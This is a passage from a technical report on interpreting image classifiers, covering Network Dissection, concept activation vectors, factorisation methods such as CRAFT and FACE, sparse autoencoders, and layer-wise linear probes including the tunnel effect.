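
The bar of 0.04 is low. If the marked and labelled areas each had 100 pixels, an overlap of 8 pixels would be enough, because 8/192 is 0.042. Some leniency is necessary, since a marked area entirely inside a labelled area ten times its size scores only 0.1. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the longer version of the paper, reports far higher scores for the best units, including scores above 0.25 for units that respond to buses and aeroplanes.

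In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, human raters found 194 of the 256 units interpretable. For those units, they accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the names other people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic names and 82% of the human ones.

A name can also fit the test images and fail elsewhere. The method called one unit "crosswalk", while people called it "horizontal lines". Both names fit a picture of a crosswalk, but only the second would lead us to expect the unit to respond to window blinds. The method also can't correctly name a unit that responds to a concept missing from Broden. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) acknowledges that the method only works if training has produced interpretable units.

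### Finding the direction of a concept

Researchers use Network Dissection to find a concept that matches a given unit. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which starts with a chosen concept and finds a direction that matches it. They illustrated the method by asking how much stripes matter to the label "zebra".

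A researcher collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and passes both through g. Some of Kim and colleagues' experiments used only 30 pictures of a concept. The researcher then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of feature vectors apart. Its list of weights, scaled to length 1, is the *concept activation vector* v. The sensitivity of class k to the concept on image x is

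S_k(x) = ∇h_k(z) · v,

which measures how fast the logit rises as z moves in the direction v. The TCAV score is the share of images of class k for which this number is positive. Since any set of pictures yields some vector, even a meaningless one, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with new random pictures, typically 500 times. They keep the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5 on average. In two well-known image classifiers, the results matched common sense in cases such as red for fire engines and stripes for zebras.

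TCAV gives little information at the last cut in ResNet-50, where only a linear head remains. The gradient of logit k is the row of weights w_k for every image. The sensitivity to a concept vector v is therefore w_k · v for every zebra image, so the score can only be 0 or 1. The sign of w_k · v isn't well defined either, because adding the same vector to every row of W can flip it without changing any probability. Comparing two classes, with (w_k − w_m) · v, avoids the sign problem.

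Further back in a network, scores can vary between images, but they are also unstable. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) traces part of the instability to the random pictures, because each random set gives a somewhat different vector. The variance of the sensitivities shrinks in proportion to 1/N as the number of pictures, N, grows. The score may still fluctuate, because it counts only the signs of the sensitivities, and even a tiny change in v can flip the sign for an image whose sensitivity is zero. In a test on GoogLeNet, *GCAV* (2025) also reports that scores jumped from layer to layer, and that in one layer every concept tested scored high for "zebra".

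The best direction for detecting a concept can also differ from the direction in which the concept moves the features, and more data would not fix this. Suppose unit 1 measures stripes plus brightness and unit 2 measures brightness alone. Adding stripes to a picture moves the features along (1, 0), but the best detector of stripes is unit 1 minus unit 2, with weights (1, −1), because the subtraction removes brightness. If a class has head weights (1, 2), adding one unit of stripes raises its logit by 1. Ignoring the scaling of v, which doesn't affect signs, TCAV would compute (1, 2) · (1, −1) = −1, which would wrongly imply that stripes count against the class.

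Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, avoid this by subtracting the average feature vector for images without the concept from the average for images with it. In the example this gives (1, 0), provided both sets are equally bright on average. They tested the method on images to which they had added artificial concepts, such as a time stamp on pictures of skin lesions. They could then measure the true direction by comparing the same image with and without the concept. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG-16, and on all three image collections, the difference of averages was closer to the true direction than the classifier's weights were. The weights were better at separating the two sets, which they had been trained to do.

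If the striped pictures show more grass than the others, the difference between the two averages includes grass as well as stripes. According to *ICON decomposition* (2026), concept activation vectors and linear probes have the same problem, because one concept's score includes the contribution of any concept correlated with it.

### The same function with different features

All these methods take the network's feature vector as given, but other feature vectors would give exactly the same outputs. For any invertible matrix A, a researcher can replace the features z with z′ = Az and the head's weights W with W′ = WA⁻¹. Then

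W′z′ = WA⁻¹Az = Wz.

A head with one class, weights W = (1, 1) and features z = (a, b) has the logit a + b. We can replace the features with their sum, a + b, and their difference, a − b.

| | Original features | Rewritten features |
|---|---|---|
| Features | (a, b) | (a + b, a − b) |
| Weights | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Logit | a + b | a + b |
| Logit for a = 3, b = 2 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 5 + 0 = 5 |
| Logit after setting feature 1 to zero | 2 | 0 |

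The classifier uses both of the original features equally, but only one of the two rewritten features. Both descriptions are correct, and no experiment on inputs and outputs could support one over the other.

The rewrite preserves every logit, and therefore every probability and prediction. Any change to the picture also has the same effect on the logits. If replacing grass with sand moves the old features by d, it moves the new ones by Ad, and W′Ad = Wd. A linear probe can recover the same properties from both versions, because weights u on z give the same result as weights uA⁻¹ on z′.

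The rewrite can change what is true of single units: the terms of the sum, the number of zero weights, the images that activate a unit most, and the effect of switching a unit off. It also changes the distances between feature vectors, unless A is a rotation or a reflection. So the statement "this class depends on only five features", which is true of Norrenbrock and colleagues' heads, is about both the function and a particular choice of features.

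Even a change of scale can make TCAV's result misleading. In the stripes example, suppose the head's weights are (3, 2). The detector (1, −1) then gives a sensitivity of 3 − 2 = 1, so stripes seem to favour the class. If unit 1 is multiplied by ten, the network computes the same function as long as the unit's weight in the head drops to 0.3. Its weight in the detector likewise drops to 0.1. The sensitivity is now 0.3 × 0.1 − 2 = −1.97, so stripes seem to count against the class. The difference of averages goes from (1, 0) to (10, 0), and the sensitivity along it is 3 in both cases. Pahde and colleagues also found that feature scaling changes the direction of a classifier's weights, and they note that people who compute concept activation vectors often neglect scaling.

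Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied how far this freedom goes when every weight in the network is trained. They analysed networks with two linear layers, which compute W₂W₁x, where W₁ is the feature extractor, with z = W₁x, and W₂ is the head. They derived equations for every pair W₁, W₂ that fits the training data as well as possible, and proved that the features can take almost any arrangement. In one example, they chose weights that arranged the feature vectors of the training items in the shape of an elephant without changing the outputs. Conversely, changing W₂ alone gives a different function of the same features. Requiring the network to do well on new data or to withstand noise in its inputs doesn't narrow down the features.

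Requiring a network to withstand noise in its weights narrows down the possible solutions. For example, suppose a network has one input, one hidden unit and one output, and its two weights, w₁ and w₂, must multiply to 1. If small random errors e₁ and e₂ disturb the weights, the output for an input of 1 is off by about w₂e₁ + w₁e₂. When the errors are independent and equally large, the variance of the output is proportional to w₁² + w₂², which is 2 for weights of 1 and 1 but about 100 for weights of 0.1 and 10. In larger networks too, the solutions that best withstand such noise keep the features and the head's weights small overall. Braun and colleagues proved that, for these solutions, the training data determine the dot product between the feature vectors of every two inputs.

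Yet this exception doesn't single out any units. Rotating all the feature vectors together leaves their dot products the same, so the features of a noise-resistant linear network are fixed only up to a rotation or reflection. The distances between images in feature space are therefore well defined, but there are no preferred axes.

They also altered a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units that classifies handwritten digits. They changed its weights until the hidden values for 1,024 training images looked like a picture of two elephants, while the predicted digit stayed the same for every training image. They constructed these networks deliberately. Before the changes, ordinary training from small initial weights had produced features that reflected the digit classes. Training may therefore favour some features over others even where the function doesn't determine which features the network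 uses.

### Whether ReLUs and training favour the units

The main reply to the rewriting argument is that real networks contain ReLUs, which act on each unit separately. In the example with sums and differences, the features (2, 3) become (5, −1), which a ReLU turns into (5, 0). The features (1, 4) become (5, −3), which a ReLU also turns into (5, 0). Later layers would then receive the same input in both cases, so applying the rewrite before a ReLU would change the function.

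*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown et al., 2022) shows that a linear rewrite can be applied before a ReLU and undone by a linear map after it only if it reorders the units and multiplies each by a positive number. The units within a ReLU layer are therefore fixed apart from their order and scale. In ResNet-50, the last ReLU comes before the feature vector z, so a researcher can still rewrite z and W, but the extractor would need an extra linear layer to produce most of the alternatives.

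This makes the units special for the network's arithmetic, but a person may still be unable to name them. Bau and colleagues tested whether units are easier to name than other directions. They took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, applied a random rotation, and ran Network Dissection on the result. The rotated directions matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units did. If nameable concepts lay in most directions, the rotation would have changed which concepts appeared but not how many. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops.

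The rotation lost no information, because the next layer can undo it. To confirm this, Zhou and colleagues retrained the later layers of an AlexNet on rotated and unrotated features. Accuracy was 50.3% before retraining and rose to 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it. A network can classify about as well whether or not its individual units match concepts people can name, so high accuracy is not evidence that they do.

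The ReLU seems to be at least part of the explanation. Godfrey and colleagues repeated the rotation test on a modified ResNet-50 and on a ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, at layers with no ReLU after the residual addition, and the share of interpretable units didn't fall. The evidence for reading ResNet-50 unit by unit therefore doesn't apply to every architecture. A name found for a unit in one network also doesn't apply to the unit in the same position in another. Experiments that swap parts between networks suggest that reordering and rescaling the units isn't enough to match those of one network to those of another.

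Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about units in an influential paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). In AlexNet and in networks for handwritten digits, they compared the images that most strongly activated single units with those that most strongly activated random directions. Judged by eye, the images in each set shared some meaningful property, and they concluded that units were no different from random combinations of units.

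Network Dissection suggests why the two results differ. Zhou and colleagues found that the top images for a rotated direction could look just as consistent, for example all showing heads, while the score over the whole collection was lower. A handful of top images is a weak test because a good extractor places similar pictures near each other, so the images at the far end of almost any direction are likely to have something in common. The rotation experiment is also limited. It compares units with random mixtures of 256 units, so a carefully chosen direction could still match a concept better than any unit does.

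### Units that respond to unrelated things

Choosing directions carefully becomes important when no single name describes what a unit responds to. A *polysemantic* unit responds to several things that seem unrelated. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) includes a unit whose visualisation is a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub, whichever image the optimisation starts from. Zhou and colleagues show a less clear case, a GoogLeNet unit that responds to jets and to white ellipsoids. These could be two concepts or one, a pale rounded shape.

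One explanation is *superposition*, which means that the network represents more features than it has units. Suppose that a dog gives the feature vector (1, 0), a bathtub gives (0, 1) and a car gives (1, 1). Unit 1 then responds to dogs and cars, and unit 2 responds to bathtubs and cars. A linear head can still tell all three apart with these logits:

- dog: z_1 − z_2
- bathtub: z_2 − z_1
- car: z_1 + z_2 − 1

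Each of the three feature vectors produces a logit of 1 for the correct class and 0 or less for the others. But the features can interfere with each other. If a picture of a dog in a bathtub produces the sum of the dog and bathtub vectors, (1, 1), the head labels it "car". This arrangement works well only if features that share units rarely occur together.

In this example, no single unit has a satisfactory name, but the difference z_1 − z_2 picks out dogs among the three. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* reports that researchers can often find directions that represent a single feature, even when individual units represent several. Learning a dictionary of concepts extends this search to many directions at once.

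In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for larger parts called *subspaces*, each of which contains all the combinations of some set of directions. In their main vision experiment, they tested whether the content of a picture and its artistic style occupy separate subspaces in Swin-Base, a vision transformer. They rendered 800 photographs in each of 800 styles, for 640,000 training images. They then trained a linear map to put content in one block of coordinates and style in another.

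The test on new images used the 99 nearest neighbours of each image within each block. The style ratio in the table is the share of neighbours with the same style in the style block, divided by that share in the content block. The content ratio is defined the same way, with style and content swapped. A ratio of 1 means no separation.

| Permitted map | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering the units | 1.10 | 1.02 |
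| Rotation | 7.23 | 2.56 |
| Any invertible linear map | 16.08 | 5.26 |

Sorting the units into two groups barely separated content from style, while a general linear map separated them well. Since such maps are very flexible, Saha and colleagues tested whether they could produce a separation even when the content and style labels were shuffled before training. With shuffled labels, the ratios stayed close to 1.

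The nearest-neighbour test shows how Swin-Base arranges content and style, but not whether its classifier depends on them separately. The evidence about function comes from small recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. These were trained on eleven simple tasks, such as responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus or reporting the stronger of two stimuli. The researchers set one subspace to zero, measured accuracy on two of the tasks, then repeated this with the other subspace. A drop in accuracy counts as intended if it occurs on the task the removed subspace was meant to serve, and as unintended if it occurs on the other task. Their index is the smaller of the two intended drops minus the larger of the two unintended drops, or zero if that difference is negative.

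In networks that use tanh, which squeezes each unit's value into the range −1 to 1, the index was 0.00 for groups of units. It rose to 0.37 after a rotation and 0.47 after a general linear map. In networks that use softplus, a smoothed ReLU, the index was already 0.59 for groups of units. This fits the idea that ReLU-like functions encourage units to take on separate roles. Acting on each unit separately can't fully explain this effect, because tanh does that too.

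Content and style were also separate in several other families of vision models, including VGG networks and ConvNeXts. ResNets were the main exception. Saha and colleagues found poor style matches in every kind of ResNet subspace they tried, and they think this suggests that ResNets store style in a form that is harder to separate with a linear map.

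## Concepts found by factoring the activations

Factorisation methods collect the feature vectors of many images and look for a small set of directions that can approximately rebuild all of them. Each direction is a candidate concept, which a person then tries to name. These methods don't need a person to think of a concept first, as TCAV does, or a labelled collection, as Network Dissection does.

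### Splitting feature vectors into parts

The usual tool is *non-negative matrix factorisation* (NMF). Fel and colleagues applied it to one class at a time in CRAFT:

1. Collect the images that the network labels "parachute", including any it gets wrong, since the aim is to explain the network and not the people who labelled the images.
2. Cut crops from these images, enlarge each crop to the network's input size and run it through g. Average pooling leaves one feature vector per crop.
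3. Stack the vectors in a table A, with one row per crop and one column per unit. No entry of A is negative.
4. Choose a number of concepts, often 25, and find two smaller tables without negative entries, U and V, that minimise ½‖A − UVᵀ‖², half the sum of the squared differences between A and UVᵀ.

Papers usually write the factorization as UWᵀ, but this report uses V instead of W to avoid confusion with the head's weights. Each column of V is a concept, a direction with one number per unit. Each row of U gives the amount of each concept in one crop. For example, with three units and two concepts, the columns of V could be v₁ = (1, 0, 2) and v₂ = (0, 3, 1).

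| Crop | Amount of v₁ | Amount of v₂ | Feature vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | (2, 0, 4) |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | (0, 3, 1) |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | (1, 3, 3) |

No number is negative, so concepts can only add to each other. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older way to compress a table, allows negative numbers, so one of its parts might be "sky minus grass", which is hard to picture.

The computer improves U while holding V fixed, then V while holding U fixed, and repeats. Each step is an easy problem, but the final U and V can depend on their starting values.

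Banning negative numbers limits how features can be rewritten, but several factorisations may also fit equally well. In the example, we could replace v₁ with v₁ + ½v₂ = (1, 1.5, 2.5). Crop 3 would then contain 1 of the new concept and ½ of v₂. But crop 1 contains v₁ without v₂, so it would need −1 of v₂, which isn't allowed, and this rules out the alternative. If parachutes and sky appeared together in every crop, the data wouldn't show where one concept ends and the other begins.

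### From factors to an explanation

CRAFT shows what a concept stands for by displaying the crops that contain the most of it. ICE, the earlier method of Zhang and colleagues, factors the activations at every position of the final grid instead of those of whole crops. It displays the training images with the highest average amount of the concept and highlights the positions where the amount is high. Both displays have the same weakness as naming a unit from its top images.

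For a new image, V stays fixed and the computer finds the non-negative amounts u that bring Vu closest to z. If e = z − Vu is the part left over, a linear head gives

s_k = Σ_j u_j (w_k · v_j) + w_k · e + b_k,

where w_k is the row of head weights for class k. ICE uses w_k · v_j as the importance of concept j, which is exact and the same for every image. The term w_k · e is the part of the logit that the concepts leave out.

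To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies each concept's amount by a random number between 0 and 1, runs the result through h, and records how the output varies. A concept's *total Sobol index* is the average output variance that would remain if all the other concepts stayed fixed, divided by the total output variance. This works for any head, including one with several layers.

With a linear head, the index for one image reduces to t_j² / Σ_l t_l², where t_j = u_j (w_k · v_j) is the concept's term in the logit. Terms of 3, −2 and 1 give indices of 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07. Squaring removes the sign, so the second concept looks fairly important for the class even though it lowers the logit. Like other breakdowns of a single logit, the index also leaves out the concept's effect on other classes.

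### Early tests with people

Zhang and colleagues judged a factorisation by its *fidelity*, meaning how closely the network's output matches the original when Vu replaces z. They measured this by the share of images that keep their label and the relative error in the logit. PCA did best on both measures, NMF came close, and clustering, which assigns each position to a single concept, did worst. With 30 or more concepts, NMF and PCA lowered accuracy by 2% to 5%. They suggested that someone who needs exact explanations could deploy the approximate model itself.

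In a user study, 157 people looked at a highlighted part of an image and picked the matching concept from five candidates. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, they were right 74.4% of the time with NMF, 66.3% with clustering and 37.8% with PCA, compared with 20% for random guessing. PCA came last in all three settings tested, despite its high fidelity. The advantage of NMF over clustering was statistically significant in only one of them.

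Fel and colleagues used a harder test, in which people studied a network's predictions with explanations and then predicted its output on new images. In a husky-or-wolf task with a biased classifier, people were right 95.5% of the time in the last session with CRAFT, 84.1% with Grad-CAM heat maps and 62.9% with no explanation. In a task on fossil leaves, CRAFT helped only slightly more than the best heat maps. In a task on how a network separated kit foxes from red foxes, people did worse with CRAFT than with no explanation (49.4% against 58.8% in the last session), and no other method helped.

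When a concept made no sense, CRAFT could split it into finer concepts by taking the 10% of crops where it was strongest and factoring their features at an earlier layer. In a test of this step, people saw five crops and had to pick the one that came from a different concept. Machine-learning experts succeeded 70% of the time with the original concepts and 75% with the finer ones, while non-experts succeeded 61% and 67% of the time. Only the non-experts' improvement was statistically significant.

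### A close reconstruction can change the prediction

NMF fits V to reconstruct the features, without regard to how the head uses them, so a small reconstruction error can change the label. Suppose the head's score for class A minus its score for class B is 10(z₁ − z₂), and an image has the features z = (1.02, 1.00). The difference is 0.2, so the label is A. If the factorisation reconstructs the features as (1.00, 1.01), the difference becomes −0.1 and the label changes to B, although the error, (−0.02, 0.01), is only about 1.6% as long as z.

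An error of the same length along (1, 1) would not have changed the lead. The squared error is the same in both cases, so minimising it does not favour the harmless error.

For a linear head, a reconstruction error e can change the lead of class k over class m by at most ‖w_k − w_m‖ ‖e‖. Here ‖w_k − w_m‖ is 14.1 and the lead is 0.2, so an error shorter than 0.2/14.1 = 0.014 cannot reverse the lead, but the actual error is 0.022. A sufficiently accurate reconstruction guarantees the same label, but the accuracy needed depends on the head's weights and the size of the lead, and NMF uses neither.

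In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) looked for this failure in a ResNet-34. They took images that the network classified correctly, replaced the features with reconstructions built from the concepts, and ran the head on these. For the COCO class "train", CRAFT's reconstructions kept the correct label for only 40% of images.

That class is an extreme case. When Akash and colleagues repeated the comparison on 500 ImageNet classes, CRAFT's reconstructions kept 97.6% of the labels on average.

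### Adding the prediction to the objective

FACE adds a penalty for changing the output:

minimise ½‖A − UVᵀ‖² + λ KL(p‖q).

Here p contains the class probabilities from the original features, q contains those from the reconstruction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ_k p_k ln(p_k/q_k), is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. The optimization adjusts U and V while g and h stay fixed.

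The theoretical support for the penalty is Pinsker's inequality:

Σ_k |p_k − q_k| ≤ √(2 KL(p‖q)).

A small divergence therefore means a small total change in the probabilities, but the label can still change. In the example above, the probabilities go from (0.550, 0.450) to (0.475, 0.525), so the label flips at a divergence of 0.011. For the runner-up to overtake the top class, the total change must be at least the gap between their original probabilities, so the label cannot change if √(2 KL) is smaller than that gap. The example doesn't meet this condition, because √(2 KL) is 0.150 and the gap is 0.100.

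Bhusal and colleagues also tested whether the head depends on the concepts, using deletion and insertion. For deletion, they rank the r concepts by Sobol index, set the top one to zero, then the top two, and so on, and measure the accuracy after each step. The score is

(1/(r + 1)) Σ_k (accuracy₀ − accuracy_k),

where accuracy₀ is the accuracy before any deletion. Insertion starts with every concept at zero, restores them in the same order and takes the area under the accuracy curve. High scores are better on both. These are the results for ResNet-34 on ten ImageNet classes, with 25 concepts per class:

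| Method | Reconstruction error | KL divergence | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.908 | 0.484 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.932 | 0.752 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.969 | 0.891 |

ICE has the smallest reconstruction error but the largest divergence, which supports the argument that reconstructing the features is the wrong target. With FACE's reconstructions, the classifier still gave every image its correct label in all the classes tested, including "train".

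It is less clear that the penalty is the cause. When Bhusal and colleagues varied λ on 10,000 ImageNet images, the average divergence was 0.302 for every value from 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵ and higher for every larger value. A penalty multiplied by 10⁻²⁵ has no practical effect, so the sweep is no evidence that one multiplied by 10⁻⁵ helped. However, in another of their tests, replacing the KL term with squared error on the logits raised the divergence from 0.220 to 0.315, which suggests that the penalty does help.

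FACE's results depended heavily on where the search started. For the class "golf", starting from the main directions of A instead of random numbers cut FACE's divergence from 1.49 to 0.09 and raised its deletion score from 0.39 to 0.92. On a small network, MobileNetV3-Large, Akash and colleagues found that FACE's reconstructions kept only 85.6% of the labels.

### Whether matching outputs identifies the concepts

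When all the images belong to one class, a factorisation can preserve every label without separating anything into parts. If a linear head scores "train" highest on each of a thousand feature vectors, it also scores "train" highest on their average. A factorisation with that average as its only concept could therefore replace every image's feature vector with the average and keep 100% of the labels.

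Akash and colleagues factored the same ResNet-34 features in two ways. Both factorisations kept every label, but their deletion scores were 0.902 and 0.507. Two sets of concepts can therefore match the network's output but differ in what they show the output depends on.

Deletion and insertion test concepts a few at a time, which is an improvement, but both scores are highest when one concept contains everything. If one of 25 concepts were the class average and the rest were negligible, the deletion score would be 0.96 and the insertion score 0.98, the highest values possible when accuracy goes from 0% with no concepts to 100% with all of them. FACE's insertion score of 0.969 is close to the maximum. Given how the score is defined, FACE's top concept alone must restore the correct label for roughly 70% of images or more. The label "fur" on such a concept may describe its most striking crops,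 while its vector represents most of a rabbit.

The methods can also find different concepts in the same network. For a classifier of hair colour, CRAFT's top concept for "gray hair" showed hair, ICE's showed the forehead and FACE's showed facial features. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies on facial features. FACE's better scores make its vector a better guide to the output, but they don't test whether that vector represents facial features. One test would be to change the hair in a photograph while leaving the face alone. Bhusal and colleagues also ran no study with people, and they acknowledge that they don't know whether the KL term makes the concepts easier or harder to understand.

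In *Why Fake?*, Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026) tested concepts by moving them between images. For each concept, their method learns one direction that detects it and another along which it changes the features. TCAV doesn't separate these two directions in the stripes example. They found 16 such pairs in a network that labels faces real or fake. They then replaced the concept amounts in one image's features with those from a second image and ran the remaining layers. The prediction matched that of the second image in 87.34% of cases, so the 16 concepts together largely determine the prediction. Because the test changes all 16 at once, it doesn't show that any single concept is named correctly. Four of the concepts barely affected the logits, although they were detected in the images.

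### Names chosen before the fit

A person has to name each NMF concept after the factorization, and the name may not fit the concept in every image. Akash and colleagues show several photographs of electric guitars in which FACE's leading concept highlights a different region in each photograph. Their method, language-anchored decomposition, starts from the names.

A language model proposes 25 short phrases for each class, such as "maple neck" and "tuning pegs" for the guitar. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, then scores how well each phrase fits each part of each training image. A small red circle drawn on the image directs CLIP to the part being scored. These scores replace U and stay fixed, so the method fits only V. Each column of V is then the direction that best accounts for the features, given where CLIP located its phrase.

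On 500 ImageNet classes, the method kept every label and scored 0.973 on insertion, against 0.952 for FACE. FACE was better on deletion, with 0.939 against 0.902. The same method scored 0.507 on deletion when U was learned freely instead of taken from CLIP, so the phrases clearly affect which directions it finds.

These scores can't show that the names are right, because swapping "maple neck" and "tuning pegs" after the fit would leave every score the same. The fixed scores also apply only during fitting. For a new image, the method doesn't use CLIP and chooses the amounts that best rebuild the features, so a "maple neck" map can highlight areas other than the neck.

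An explanation can contain only phrases from the list. If many guitar photographs carried a shop's watermark and the network relied on it, the list would have no phrase for the watermark. The fit would instead attribute the watermark's effect on the features to whichever phrases tended to occur with it.

On medical images, the deletion score was 0.954 for retinal photographs, well ahead of FACE's 0.863, but only 0.418 for skin lesions. In the skin images, the concepts mostly highlighted the border of the lesion and the surrounding skin. Removing them left most of the evidence inside the lesion intact, so the prediction often stayed the same.

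### Sparse autoencoders

NMF usually gives each class its own short list of concepts, so a "wheel" found for buses has no connection to a "wheel" found for cars. A *sparse autoencoder* learns one long list for all classes. It is a small network that computes

u = ReLU(Ez + c), then ẑ = Du,

and its training makes ẑ close to z while keeping most of u at zero. Each column of D is a concept. There can be many more concepts than units, which suits superposition. The amounts for a new image come from one matrix multiplication instead of a search.

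A sparse autoencoder has the same weakness as NMF if the later layers still receive the original features z, since its reconstruction ẑ may lead to a different prediction. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) puts the autoencoder inside the network, so the later layers receive only ẑ. The prediction then depends only on the concepts, as it does in models whose designers choose the concepts in advance. *FaCT* uses 8,192 or 16,384 concepts and usually allows at most 32 to be active at each position.

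They also replaced the ordinary network with a B-cos network. A B-cos unit with weights w of length 1 computes (w · x) |cos(w, x)|^(B−1), where B is a constant greater than 1. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix that depends on that input. Since neither these layers nor the autoencoder adds constants, the calculation for a given image reduces to one weighted sum. Each logit is therefore exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions, and each concept's activity is exactly the sum of the pixels' contributions.

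ImageNet accuracy fell by less than 3 percentage points. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also measured whether a concept picks out similar things in different images. They used features from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, to compare the highlighted pixels, and subtracted the similarity expected from random highlighting. The score was 0.37 for their concepts and 0.09 for the channels of a B-cos network. In a study, 38 people also rated the concepts as much easier to interpret than the channels. Showing which pixels activated a concept raised the ratings further, by about half a point out of five for concepts in earlier layers.

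Because all classes share the concepts, FaCT can compare two logits term by term. In one case, the network labelled a basketball picture "volleyball". Concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to both logits, while other concepts contributed to only one.

Even when the concepts' contributions sum exactly to the logit, deleting a concept may not lower the logit by that concept's contribution, because the weights depend on the features and the deletion also changes the weights on the other concepts. In deletion tests, removing concepts in order of contribution did lower the logit and the accuracy faster than removing them in order of Sobol index. Part of the drop in earlier layers came from a few concepts that were active on every image, which Parchami-Araghi and colleagues think represent average features. When they protected these concepts from deletion, the sudden drop disappeared,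 but ranking by contribution still did better than the other rankings.

FaCT explains more of g than the NMF methods do, because it can also express a late concept as a sum of earlier ones. In one school bus picture, a "curve" concept contributed 2.9% of the activity of "wheel". But each sum describes only one image. To say what makes g respond to wheels in general, a person still has to look at the top images and guess. Participants gave some of the concepts low ratings even with the pixels highlighted. FaCT also explains a new network, so its concepts may differ from those of an ordinary ResNet-50 already in use.

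## Where to divide the network

Every factorisation method starts from the activations at one layer, and the choice of layer affects the result. CRAFT, for example, gets finer concepts by moving to an earlier layer. A researcher can divide a feedforward network almost anywhere, but if training made the early layers extract features and the late layers classify, the boundary between them would be the natural place. Researchers have looked for this boundary by training new classifiers at every layer and by joining parts of different networks.

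### Linear probes at every layer

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio attached a linear probe after each of the sixteen residual blocks of a trained ResNet-50. Each probe learned to predict the ImageNet class from one block's output. Alain and Bengio first pooled each channel's grid of values into a single number, because using the full grids would have made the probes enormous.

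| Position of the probe | Channels | Error on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 3 | 99% |
| After block 1 | 256 | 94% |
| After block 3 | 256 | 88% |
| After block 7 | 512 | 76% |
| After block 13 | 1,024 | 51% |
| After block 16 | 2,048 | 31% |

The error fell at every block except the eighth, where it rose by one point. The largest drop at a single block was ten points. The decline was steady, with no apparent boundary between the feature extractor and the classifier.

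The later layers don't contain more information about the image, since the network computes each layer from the one before. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the digits in its image file. The printout has at least as much information, but only the photograph would warn anyone in time. In the same way, a probe measures how easily a linear classifier can read the class from the features. (It doesn't show that the network itself reads them that way.)

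Some of the rise also has little to do with what the network learned. The probe after block 16 receives eight times as many numbers as the probe after block 1, which helps it classify. In a small, untrained network for handwritten digits, the probe error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers, with most of the improvement at the first ReLU.

### The tunnel effect

In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) found a much sharper division. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, and put a probe on every layer. Probe accuracy rose quickly over the early layers and then levelled off. They call the layers on this plateau the *tunnel*. It begins where a probe first reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy or, by a stricter standard, 98%.

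| Network | Number of layers | Layer where probes reach 95% | Layer where probes reach 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 13 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG-19 | 19 | 7 | 7 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | 20 | 29 |

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) has only fully connected layers. In VGG-19, the twelve layers after the seventh barely improve a linear classifier's ability to tell the ten classes apart.

These later layers mostly compress the features. Masarczyk and colleagues counted the directions in which the features have at least a thousandth of the variance they have in the main direction. In the MLP and VGG-19, this count fell over the course of the tunnel to about ten, the number of classes. In VGG-19, the features of images in the same class also moved closer together, while the centres of the classes moved apart.

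The trained network still needs its tunnel, despite the plateau. When researchers reset the tunnel's weights to their values before training, performance dropped significantly, even though training had changed those weights relatively little. Removing these layers requires a new head or new training. VGG networks trained from scratch with fewer layers did about as well as the full network, as long as they had at least as many layers as the part before the tunnel.

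Compression removes information that other tasks need. Masarczyk and colleagues trained new probes on the CIFAR-10 networks to recognise ten classes from a different dataset, CIFAR-100. These probes usually did best at the last layer before the tunnel and got worse inside it. In another experiment, they trained a VGG-19 on five of the CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, which made it forget much of the first task. A new linear head trained on the first five classes reached 74.4% accuracy on the features from just before the tunnel, but only 56.1% when those features were also passed through the tunnel layers saved from the first task.

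There is a real change partway through these networks, but its position depends on the threshold and the task. Raising the threshold from 95% to 98% moves it by nine layers in ResNet-34. With the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the same ResNet-34 reaches the 95% threshold at layer 29 instead of layer 20. Adding layers to the MLP lengthened the tunnel and left the part before it the same length.

### How general the tunnel is

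CIFAR-10 has few classes and tiny images, so the tunnel might be a product of easy tasks. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, tested this with 64 networks and 8,604 probes. They measured the tunnel by its cost on other image collections:

share retained = 100 × (probe accuracy at the last layer before the head) / (probe accuracy at the best layer).

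If the best layer gives 80% accuracy on a collection of flower photographs and the last layer gives 60%, the network retains 75% of its best accuracy. Averaged over eight collections, 39 networks retained less than 80%, which Harun and colleagues call a strong tunnel. Another 13 had medium tunnels and 8 had weak ones. The remaining 4 retained at least 95%, a negligible loss.

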